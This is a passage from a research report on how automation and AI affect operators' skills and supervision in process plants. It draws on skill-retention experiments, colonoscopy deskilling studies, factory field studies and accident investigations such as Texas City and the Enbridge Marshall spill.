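In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

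The researchers had no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft, so they could not measure how much skill each pilot had lost. Still, the contrast between the two kinds of skill qualifies Bainbridge's prediction that manual skill deteriorates. An operator who controlled levels by hand for ten years may still do it tolerably after a long break. Whether that operator would recognise a stuck sensor may be a greater concern.

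Diagnostic skill can also last for months without practice. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained people extensively on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, similar to AutoCAMS, and retested 17 of them after eight months without practice. The researchers expected a general decline but did not find one, although during complex faults people concentrated more on the main control task and less on their other duties. The group was small, but the result suggests that thorough initial training can protect a skill for much longer than a short course does.

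### Two weeks away from a start-up

The most detailed evidence on plant procedures comes from Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and their colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments with 240 engineering students, who learned the 13-step start-up of a simulated waste-water plant. For example, students set the flow through a valve, waited until a tank held 200 litres and then opened the next valve. They had three or four minutes to finish, and every 50 seconds they also had to report the level of another tank.

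One experiment used a fixed sequence. In another, the sequence branched, so that students had to choose the last steps according to a temperature. In the third, they had to run a short second sequence alongside the main one. Initial training took two hours, and the researchers excluded 14 students who did not reach the required output. Two weeks later, the remaining students tried again without the manual. Those who had practised nothing in between did badly:

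| Start-up | Gas produced after training | Gas produced two weeks later | Mistakes after training | Mistakes two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 337 litres | 83 litres | 11% | 53% |
| Branching sequence | 396 litres | 19 litres | 25% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 490 litres | 44 litres | 27% | 64% |

(Mistakes are a percentage of those possible.)

These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four training attempts with the first attempt at the retest. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019), on a later experiment with the fixed sequence, allows a fairer comparison because it reports the last training attempt instead of the best. Results for students who had no refresher still fell from about 359 litres to 138.

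But they recovered quickly. By the third attempt at the retest, their output no longer differed significantly from that of students who had practised in the meantime. This fits a theory that Frank and Kluge use, in which learned material stays in long-term memory but becomes harder to retrieve as other memories compete with it. In a real plant, though, a restart that goes wrong on the first attempt can damage equipment before the operator has a chance to remember the procedure.

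A written exam might not reveal that operating skills have faded. Students with and without the refresher scored about the same on a knowledge test, but they took it after five start-ups, which could have brought the knowledge back.

Students who had no refresher also got worse at the extra monitoring task. In Frank and Kluge's experiments, they reported the other tank's level two or three times per start-up after training, but averaged less than one report at the retest. Recalling the procedure probably took attention they needed to watch the rest of the plant.

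Stress had a similar effect. Before the retest, Kluge and colleagues put half of their 76 students through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. The stress did not significantly reduce the gas these students produced, but they made fewer level reports. Among students who had practised, those under stress averaged 2.4 reports out of 3, while the others made all 3. A supervisor who hovers during a restart may therefore see the operator follow the procedure correctly but miss that the operator is neglecting other checks.

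### Which refreshers worked

One week after training, Frank and Kluge gave three-quarters of their students a refresher of about 30 minutes. At the end of training, each group had made an average of about 20 per cent of the possible mistakes across the three experiments, but two weeks later the groups differed widely.

| Refresher | What students did | Mistakes at the retest |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 61% |
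| Practice | Four start-ups, with the manual available | 32% |
| Skill test | One start-up alone, without the manual | 49% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | Exercises on a computer, such as putting steps in order and finding errors, without running the plant | 48% |

Practice clearly worked best, but students who practised did four start-ups, while those who took the skill test did one. The experiments therefore don't show whether practice is a better method or just gave students more repetitions. Frank and Kluge suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but the figures for mistakes support that only weakly.

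The branching start-up was harder to refresh. Together, the three refreshers did not significantly improve output or reduce mistakes compared with no refresher. Students who had only rehearsed averaged less than a litre of gas, compared with 160 litres for those who had taken the skill test. Knowing the steps on paper seems to prepare people poorly for a procedure that depends on reading the plant's condition.

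Two weeks is much shorter than the years that can pass between rare faults, and the students were beginners. Research on medical emergencies covers longer gaps. *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based training of pediatric procedural skills* compared groups of emergency physicians at different times after training in procedures they seldom perform on children. Performance was 15 per cent lower after half a year, stayed level for some years and by the fourth year was no better than that of physicians without the training. Clinical experience did not correlate with performance, so general experience evidently does not maintain skill in a rare procedure. The exact shape of the decline is uncertain because the groups contained different people.

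Even simple refreshers can help people retain skills. *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation* describes a randomised trial with novice anaesthesia and intensive-care doctors. A session three months after training improved newborn-resuscitation skills at six months, whether it used a full simulator or an on-screen simulation. Ruhr University Bochum, describing a review of skill decay in high-risk industries, reports that even watching a video can help, but that less experienced employees gain more from practical exercises than from mental repetition.

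Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, tested short refreshers in the chemical industry. In one of their studies, 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergency tasks in virtual reality. Vogel and colleagues note that aviation and shipping have well-established refresher training, but the chemical industry has no comparable standard.

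### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI and deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works. Like an operator, the doctor has to notice something unusual in a stream of mostly normal information.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared only examinations done without AI, from about three months before the introduction and three months after it. The 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

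They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Forgetting through disuse is also unlikely, because the doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the AI made them less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. That would be complacency carrying over to days when the automation is off, and the remedy might differ from refresher training.

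Something other than AI may have caused part of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex did not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

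The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. In the same later months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the original 28.4 per cent, although such systems usually raise detection in trials. Either the doctors' own contribution had fallen too far for the AI to make up for it, or the patients had changed. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination stayed the same.

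*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since tested for deskilling with a different design. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and finally after its removal, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

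| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before AI was introduced and after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times those before AI (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a moderate loss, but there is no sign of one as large as the Polish figures suggest. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year observational study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced.

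Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after the AI is gone. A control room is closer to the Polish situation, because its AI would run on nearly every shift and the operator would suddenly have to work without it when it failed.

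### Learning with the answer on the screen

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but Pedersen and colleagues could not show that the gain lasted. The doctors' unaided detection rate ended at 36.3 per cent, higher than it started, but the increase almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Several of these doctors performed only a few examinations in the last phase. The group also gained well over a year of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the AI. The trial had no group that learned without AI over the same period, so it cannot show how the doctors would have done without it.

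*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot, some used a tutor version that gave hints designed with teachers and avoided giving the answer, and the rest had no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the tutor version by 127 per cent. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the group with no AI.

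School mathematics is very different from running a separator, but the same mechanism could affect trainee operators. A trainee who reads "jammed outlet valve" on an advice panel resolves the disturbance without connecting the valve position to the rising level. The trainee's record looks excellent as long as the panel works. Requiring trainees to enter their own diagnosis before the panel shows one might avoid the harm, although the school experiment suggests that this would protect learning rather than improve it.

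### How a firm can fail to notice

An entire organisation can fail to notice that its staff are losing skill while the automation is running and results are good. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm whose employees had relied for years on software to do part of their expert work. The loss became apparent when the firm stopped using the software and the accountants had to do that work themselves.

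Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which employees came to rely more on the software, paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its results less thoroughly. Their skills eroded, which made them more dependent on the software. Managers also became complacent because the results were still correct. The employees remained accountable for work they no longer fully understood, and neither they nor their managers necessarily recognised the problem.

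A case study of one firm cannot show how common this is, and the software automated accounting rules rather than learning from data. But the case does explain why a plant shouldn't expect to detect declining operator skill from its usual figures. Output, trips and alarm counts measure the operator and the automation together, so they can get better every year if the automation improves while the operator deteriorates.

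### Skills that a plant can afford to lose

Some lost skills are not worth saving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once worried that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. The loss occurred but mattered much less than he had expected because, in his account, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

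This is one surgeon's recollection, but the argument is sound where the new technology also handles the emergencies that once required the old skill. On the separator, operators could safely forget how to hold the level by hand if an independent controller with its own sensor reliably took over whenever the main one failed, but not if the plant's emergency plan still told them to switch to manual. A skill's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it is obsolete. To find out, engineers would have to go through the credible failures, including failures of the AI, and list what each one still requires a person to do.

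Technology can also build skills that ordinary work never taught. Few operators of older plants practised dealing with a stuck level sensor, because the fault seldom happened. A simulator can reproduce it every month, and an AI tutor could vary the fault and withhold help until the operator had tried. Operators trained this way might diagnose rare faults better than predecessors who controlled everything by hand. The refresher studies make this plausible, but the plant has to schedule the practice. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

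### What a plant would have to measure

To find out whether its operators are losing skill, a plant has to test them before it switches the AI on, then retest them without the AI at intervals and compare the results with that baseline.

| Ability | Test in a simulator, with the AI off | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Hold the separator level through a surge; record how far it swings | The same operator's results before the AI |
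| Recall of procedures | Restart after a trip without prompts; count mistakes | The same operator's results before the AI |
| Diagnosis | Find an unfamiliar fault, such as a stuck sensor; record the time and the cause named | The same operator's results on a different fault of similar difficulty |
| Newcomers' skills | All three tests | Earlier recruits with the same length of service who trained without the AI |

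The first attempt should count most, because Kluge's students looked competent again by the third. Later attempts are worth recording too, since they show whether an operator needs a short refresher or full retraining. Trainers should avoid comparing an operator's best baseline run with a single later one, because almost anyone would appear to have declined.

Scores can change for reasons other than the AI, as the Polish screening suspension shows. A plant could introduce the AI on one unit at a time and test the crews on every unit. If scores fell only where crews had the AI, the AI would be a more likely cause than a new shift pattern or a harder set of test faults. The plant would also have to record how often each operator practised, because the tests also give operators practice and could hide the loss they are meant to detect.

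Small plants would struggle to get a clear answer from pass-or-fail results. If *p*₁ is the share of runs that succeed before the AI and *p*₂ the share afterwards, the number of independent runs needed in each period is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual threshold of significance. Detecting a fall in correct diagnoses from 80 to 65 per cent would take about 135 runs before and 135 after. Timing each diagnosis and comparing operators with their own earlier results would reduce that number, as would pooling results from several plants that use the same system.

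## What operators say and what field studies observe

Interviews and workplace studies can indicate whether operators read an AI's advice, switch it off or work around it on an ordinary shift, which skill tests in a simulator cannot. However, few researchers have studied plants that use AI from the inside, and those who have mostly found tools that give advice. The evidence about screens that rearrange themselves consists largely of opinions about systems that hardly anyone has used.

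### From the pulp to the screen

Workers were losing direct contact with industrial processes long before today's AI. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff described American pulp mills that moved operators from the machinery into computerised control rooms. Operators who had judged pulp by feel and smell now had to judge it by numbers on a screen, and some found it hard to believe that the numbers stood for anything real. Zuboff argued that operators now needed to reason about the process from symbols, and that they could learn this skill if managers gave them information and the authority to act on it.

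That was conventional computerisation, but the loss of contact has continued. Öberg notes that control-room operators no longer have cues such as sound and vibration, so they depend more on the interface. Someone standing beside the separator might hear that the outlet valve had not moved, but an operator in the control room has only the valve-position reading, which an adaptive interface might hide.

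### Eight interviews, two of them with operating staff

Öberg's thesis is about how generative AI could adapt the screens used in oil and gas production. Öberg wrote it with the research centre of ABB, a large maker of control systems, using interviews, a literature review and a design workshop.

The abstract refers to interviews with eight operators, but the participant list includes only one operator and one operator leader, both in pulp and paper. The three participants from oil and gas were a process control designer, a project leader and a performance manager. The other three were an interface designer, a user-experience lead in mining and an AI lead in research. Much of what the thesis reports about operators is therefore second-hand. The interviews also included a question about what concerns operators would have if an interface began adapting automatically, which prompted participants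 to raise worries.

The operator had learned where everything was on the screen and expected that moving things would slow the search for a fault. The operator leader compared a display that changes with the context to someone moving the folders on a computer desktop. Their objection is consistent with the menu experiments, in which frequent rearrangement slowed people down.

Both were much more positive about help with alarms and troubleshooting. The operator liked the idea of an alarm screen that stayed in one place but changed its contents to show possible actions and what had resolved the same alarm before. This would let operators keep scanning the screens as they had practised, although the software could still select misleading evidence. The operator leader wanted quicker access to notes and other records during a disturbance, and help noticing things that people stop seeing when they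 look at the same screens for too long.

The performance manager suggested emphasising fast-changing readings and making stable ones less prominent. This would be risky when the separator's level sensor sticks at 50 per cent, because the false reading is stable. The manager also asked for protection against sensor faults, and this example shows why that would have to come first.

The two pulp-and-paper interviewees disagreed about forecasts. The operator leader was open to them, but the operator saw no need for them because anticipating where a trend will lead is part of an operator's expertise. The operator did want to simulate the effect of a change before making it. With simulation, the operator would still predict what the process needs and use the software to test that prediction, which would probably keep the skill in use better than forecasts would.

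The operator had also worked with an AI monitoring system. It was mostly reliable but could freeze when values diverged sharply, and someone then had to intervene by hand to keep the process running smoothly. Because this account describes something that happened, it is stronger evidence than an opinion about an imagined screen. It also matches Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves the hardest cases to people. Operators can at least tell from a freeze that something is wrong, which they cannot do from a plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

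### Six principles and a one-hour workshop

Öberg derived six design principles from the interviews and the literature. Six designers in an online workshop then had ten minutes to read three of the principles and sketch a screen for separating oil and water.

| Principle | How it might work on the separator | Use in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the layout stable and predictable | AI suggestions appear in one fixed panel, and the level, flows and valve position never move | Two designers |
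| Use emphasis sparingly | Only abnormal readings are coloured, and a suggestion looks different from an alarm | Two designers |
| Add context to alarms | The high-level alarm opens a list of possible causes, remedies and earlier cases | All six designers |
| Retrieve information and preserve continuity over time | A handover note warns that a recent set-point change has not yet taken full effect | Not shown |
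| Match adaptation to the time available and the AI's confidence | The panel changes less when the level is rising fast or the fault is unfamiliar | Not shown |
| Make adaptation transparent and controllable | The panel gives its reason for highlighting the inflow, and the operator can dismiss it | Not shown |

The designers found the three principles clear, and four of them used only the alarm principle. One asked how operators could be sure that the AI's information had not become biased or less accurate over time, a concern that none of the six principles fully addresses. The workshop shows that designers can understand and use some of the principles, but not that the principles make supervision safer, because no operators took part and the designs were static pictures. Öberg acknowledges this and recommends testing a working prototype with operators over an extended period.

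Such a test would have to resolve a conflict between two of the principles. In an alarm flood, operators need a lot of context but have very little time, so the alarm principle would give them more help while the timing principle would limit it. The AI lead's partial solution was to let software change how it presents or ranks information, but to set much stricter limits on its actions as response time gets shorter.

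Several interviewees said that an operator starting a shift can notice a deviation that the previous operator missed. Reading the AI's handover note first may make this less likely, so a plant could have the incoming operator check the main trends before reading the note.

### Turned cards and a covered camera

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) reports on AI assistants in two European detergent factories. Over two years, the researchers tried four versions and analysed 251 comments from 40 operators, managers and technicians. In the first version, a researcher played the assistant through a headset. The last used GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, to answer questions from the factories' documents and operators' reports. Current models are far better, so complaints about GPT-3.5's command of language are out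 of date, but the social problems still apply.

The assistants mainly provided decision support. Some versions also had a small adaptive feature that tracked people with cameras and offered ready-made replies based on which machine the operator was standing near. The workers' council had approved the cameras and the tracking was anonymous, but one operator refused to take part and someone put a sticker over a lens. Another operator had no objection and wanted cameras along the whole line.

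An interface needs data about what operators are doing to adapt to them, so operators who resist being monitored could prevent it from adapting. Sensors can also distort the data. Pereira and colleagues warn that wearable motion-capture equipment can hinder movement and change how people behave. An interface might then adapt to how someone works while being measured rather than how they normally work.

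Kernan Freire and colleagues also observed workarounds that had nothing to do with AI. Operators often skipped tasks they considered non-essential. One said people frequently turned round the cards for routine maintenance without doing the work. Operators often did not use the digital system for reporting problems, which they called unreliable. The standard work instructions at one factory dated from 2003 or 2004.

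An AI system trained on the maintenance records would treat some skipped tasks as completed. If a plant required operators to confirm that they had checked the AI's advice, they could confirm without checking, just as they turned cards round for tasks they had skipped.

One assistant used a model trained on past production data to recommend running the production line faster, slower or at the same speed. Managers wanted everyone to follow a single best practice. One operator replied that products and line conditions vary, and some products foam and need to run slowly, but another wanted to know how colleagues had reached higher speeds. If an operator rejects advice to speed up, a log records the same override whether the operator has noticed foam or simply prefers their own method. To learn the reason, researchers would have to ask the operator soon afterwards and compare the answer with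 the state of the line.

Operators could only predict how the assistant would affect training and staffing. One thought it would reduce training time and ease staff shortages. Another expected newcomers to become independent sooner but did not expect their training to get shorter. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that operators could consult the assistant before calling a coworker. This would save experienced people time, but newcomers might have fewer of the conversations they learn from.

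The project lasted two years, but most participants tried an assistant for half an hour or less. The study is therefore good evidence of how people react to such a tool at first, but not of the habits they would form with it.

### When operators can switch the AI off

At the Big West refinery, AI controls part of the process autonomously rather than adapting the operator's interface. An article from the system's vendor, Imubit, in the refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes its use on a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and other light components from heavier ones. Results had previously varied depending on which operator was at the console. Imubit trained a controller by reinforcement learning on a model of the process, and the controller now adjusts the heating and the temperature of the liquid returning to the column.

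Because operators can turn the controller off, the article advises companies to build the deepest trust with them. The refinery also used the AI models for hands-on operator training and later extended the training to other process units. PTQ reports that operators' practical skills improved, but the claim comes from a company that sells the system and would need to be checked with the kind of unaided test described earlier.

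A high rate of use does not necessarily mean that operators are supervising a controller well. Suppose a refinery's controller works badly on 10 shifts out of 1,000. Operators switch it off on 20 shifts, but only 2 of these are among the bad ones. They have left it on for 98 per cent of shifts and caught only a fifth of its failures. To judge their supervision, the refinery would have to compare each switch-off with what the controller was doing at the time.

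*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool deployed in the control room of an electricity transmission grid. Most tools make one recommendation for the operator to accept or reject, but GridOptions shows evidence for and against several options. This is meant to keep operators from relying on the AI too much or too little. It may well encourage comparison, but an operator in a hurry could still choose the first option every time. To find out, observers would need to record whether operators looked at the evidence against an option before choosing it.

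### Who gets into the plant, and whom they ask

Researchers can study only the plants that give them access. For *Process industry disrupted*, Vegter, Blok and Wesselink developed relations with six companies, but four eventually declined to take part. Managers considered the project too academic or saw little direct benefit in interviews. Most of the companies had no AI yet, and those with new tools were not ready to have them scrutinized. If companies with troubled projects are the most reluctant, published field studies will make industrial AI look better than it is.

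Vegter and colleagues studied a chemical plant before it introduced a data-analysis tool and a pharmaceutical plant after it had introduced one. Because of the pandemic, operators showed them the plants by video. They found that engineers treated the plant as a technical system to keep changing, while operators had a closer, almost symbiotic relationship with the process. They warn that such tools could give engineers more power to redefine operators' work and could change how operators perceive the process. The second warning resembles Zuboff's account of the pulp mills, but the researchers did not measure any loss of attention.

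A company that lets researchers in may still not give them access to the people who use the system. Partnership on AI's *Case Study Tata Steel* (2019) examined efforts to introduce AI at a Dutch steel plant. It drew on interviews with executives, plant managers, project managers and data scientists, but no plant operators. Kernan Freire and colleagues did reach operators, but they note that factory managers often insist on being present during such research, which can make workers less candid.

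Surveys could reach more people, but their results can depend on the sponsor and the wording. *The Trust Architecture of Industrial AI*, a survey report from Infinite Uptime, which sells industrial AI, lists barriers to acting on AI recommendations. Respondents chose an average of 2.1 barriers each. The most common was workforce adoption and change management at 60 per cent, followed by conflicts with production priorities at 46 per cent and low trust in the recommendations at 40 per cent.

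"Workforce adoption" describes the problem from a manager's point of view. An operator with the same experience might have cited unreliable advice or lack of time. Infinite Uptime also starts from a "technically sound recommendation" that staff then defer, question or ignore, and treats this as a failure of execution. But if a plant relies on its operators to catch bad advice, questioning recommendations is part of their job. The survey indicates why companies struggle to get recommendations carried out, but it doesn't show how control-room staff check them.

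### Fears, events and unnoticed lapses

People's fears only partly match what they report having happened. The frozen monitor is a real case of AI failing in difficult conditions, as some feared it would. Those who feared surveillance were objecting to cameras that were already there, though their objection did not depend on anyone misusing the recordings. The objection to screens that rearrange themselves was mostly a prediction. A manager at one of the detergent factories also warned that inadequate answers could endanger safety, but did not describe an accident.

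Öberg's interviewees spoke mainly about control, trust and predictability. The findings include no reports of operators checking the process less, or forgetting how to run it, because of AI. This is only weak evidence that neither had happened. People can easily notice that a screen has frozen or a button has moved, but they won't remember failing to check a reading unless it causes trouble. Skill can also fade unnoticed, as it did at the accounting firm.

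Studies of only a few operators can also miss common faults. If researchers choose two operators at random and neither has experienced a certain fault, it could still have affected as many as 78 per cent of all operators, because at that rate two people would both have escaped it about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22). A single credible report shows that a problem can occur, but not how often.

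People are poor judges of their own complacency, and larger samples would not correct for that. Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, tested 20 people in a chemical-plant simulator with an AI diagnostic tool that sometimes failed. When it failed, they reported trusting and relying on it less, but they kept following its wrong diagnoses. Managers who only asked operators whether they trusted the AI could therefore be reassured by sceptical answers from people who were still following its recommendations.

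## What industrial accident investigations show

Accident investigators can check operators' accounts against other evidence, such as control-system data, radio recordings and tests on the failed equipment. They can often work out what was happening in a plant minute by minute and compare it with what the operators saw.

The four accidents below involved conventional control systems, and investigators did not attribute any of them to an interface that learns. These accidents are direct evidence about supervision through ordinary screens and alarms, but any conclusions drawn from them about adaptive interfaces are inferences.

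### A level that fell while the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a 52-metre tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom, and the night shift had filled the tower past that span. A high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on throughout the accident. A separate backup alarm failed to sound.

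The day shift restarted the flow shortly before 10 a.m. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, kept the outlet valve closed because he understood that he should not send the heavy product to storage. He also wanted a high level in the tower to protect a furnace downstream. Over the next three hours, the level shown on his screen fell even though the tower was filling.

| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
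|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% of the transmitter's span (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

At 1:14 p.m. the tower overflowed. Relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The vapour exploded six minutes later, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The board operator had been watching the level and believed the reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up. The silence of the backup alarm seemed to confirm it. When the pressure rose, the crew blamed overheating, which had happened in earlier start-ups, and vented the tower. They could not check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years.

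The flow readings could have exposed the error. About 20,000 barrels a day were going in, while the outflow reading wrongly showed about 4,100 leaving. Even with that false figure, the readings differed by about 100,000 litres an hour. But the two flows were on different screens, the control system did not calculate the difference, and BP had not trained operators to calculate it. The same comparison would reveal a stuck level sensor on the separator.

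The CSB accepted that operators' errors were immediate causes of the accident but looked for the conditions behind them. One person was running three units during a start-up. BP had estimated that the three units would take 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in normal operation. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. The CSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed by making the crew focus on the pressure instead of its cause. It also blamed poor training, supervision, communication and maintenance, but did not list complacency among the conditions.

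EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that BP's own investigation put more weight on staff not following procedures. The CSB's examination of 19 start-ups over five years, including the fatal one, weakens that explanation. In 15 of them, the level had gone above the transmitter's range. Operators ran the tower high because too little liquid could damage the furnace, and managers had neither corrected the practice nor updated the procedure.

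An adaptive interface might have helped by showing inflow and outflow together as soon as a start-up began, but a fixed display could have done the same. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already recommended process overviews and, where appropriate, summaries of material flows after a similar accident at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994.

An interface that learned from the earlier start-ups might have made things worse. The high-level alarm had been active for more than 50 hours across the 19 start-ups, usually without disaster, so the software might have learned to treat it as unimportant. Software that estimated the danger from the level transmitter would also have used the false reading.

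### A familiar explanation for low pressure

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline operated by the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, during the last stages of a planned shutdown. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Marshall, Michigan* (2012), says that the rupture went undiscovered for more than 17 hours, during which Enbridge restarted the line twice. The two restarts accounted for 81 per cent of the 3.2 million litres that escaped.

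Alarms reached Enbridge's control room in Edmonton, Canada, but the staff attributed them to column separation, a gap that forms in the oil inside a pipe when pressure drops. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012), they thought they needed to pump more oil to restore the flow, and shift changes added to the confusion. Canada's pipeline regulator at the time, the National Energy Board, found that Enbridge misinterpreted a series of alarms and did not follow approved procedures. The control room learned of the rupture from a telephone call the next morning and isolated that section of pipe within minutes.

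The wrong explanation was plausible. InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that the same line had had three column separations in the previous 12 months, the latest about a month before the rupture. If a pipeline had three separations a year and one rupture every 30 years, and both set off the same alarms, operators who always assumed a separation would be right 90 times out of 91. Their experience would reinforce the assumption, even though the one mistake could be disastrous.

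A firm time limit can protect against this because operators do not have to identify a rupture before they stop pumping. Enbridge adopted such a limit, a ten-minute rule, after a rupture in 1991. The Tyee's *Marking 20 years* (2012) describes how staff broke the rule in 2010 and pumped oil for more than an hour.

The NTSB also found failures outside the control room. The Associated Press reported that the board blamed the spill on Enbridge's failure to deal adequately with pipe cracks it had known about since 2005 and on its slow response. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* adds that the board cited the dismissed alarms as evidence of inadequate training and called the rupture an "organizational accident".

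An adaptive interface might have helped by comparing the oil entering the pipe with the oil leaving it, and by displaying a possible rupture more prominently the longer the low pressure lasted. But the line's data from the previous year contained three column separations and no ruptures. Software trained on that data might have labelled the alarms "column separation" and made the operators' mistake more convincing. The ten-minute rule would be safer if the software could not change it.

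### An alarm every 12 seconds

At the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, operators had too many alarms to interpret. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours up to 6:49 p.m. on 20 September 2022, an average of about 52 every ten minutes. The CSB says a person cannot respond effectively when alarms average far more than ten every ten minutes.

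The trouble began the previous evening with a level gauge that the refinery had replaced during maintenance. The gauge measured water at the bottom of a drum of naphtha, a flammable liquid distilled from crude oil. Water would now start to spill into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69 per cent, instead of 100 per cent as with the old gauge, but nobody had told the operators. Water spilled over and disturbed equipment downstream. The next morning a vibrating pipe broke, one unit had to shut down, and the main crude-oil tower was unstable for much of the day.

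At about 5:40 p.m., the level in the naphtha drum rose from 65 to 89 per cent in less than two minutes. The only normal outlet still available was already full. To keep liquid out of a compressor, a board operator opened a valve to a gas plant that the refinery had bypassed that morning, expecting the plant to hold the excess. The day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of that plant's tower, and the night shift did not know this. The tower filled, and naphtha overflowed through the open bypass into a drum that normally held fuel gas.

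When a high-level alarm appeared for the fuel-gas drum, the board operator radioed colleagues outside, who began to drain the drum. The supervisor and others believed it contained a water-based solution, as it usually had when liquid got in before. One gauge, calibrated for that solution, levelled off at about 67 per cent when the drum was full. The reading then dropped to zero when workers opened a valve beside the gauge, giving the false impression that the drum was emptying.

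Two workers, who were brothers, removed a cover from another valve and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m. and killed them both. At 7:04 p.m. a board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve feeding the overflow.

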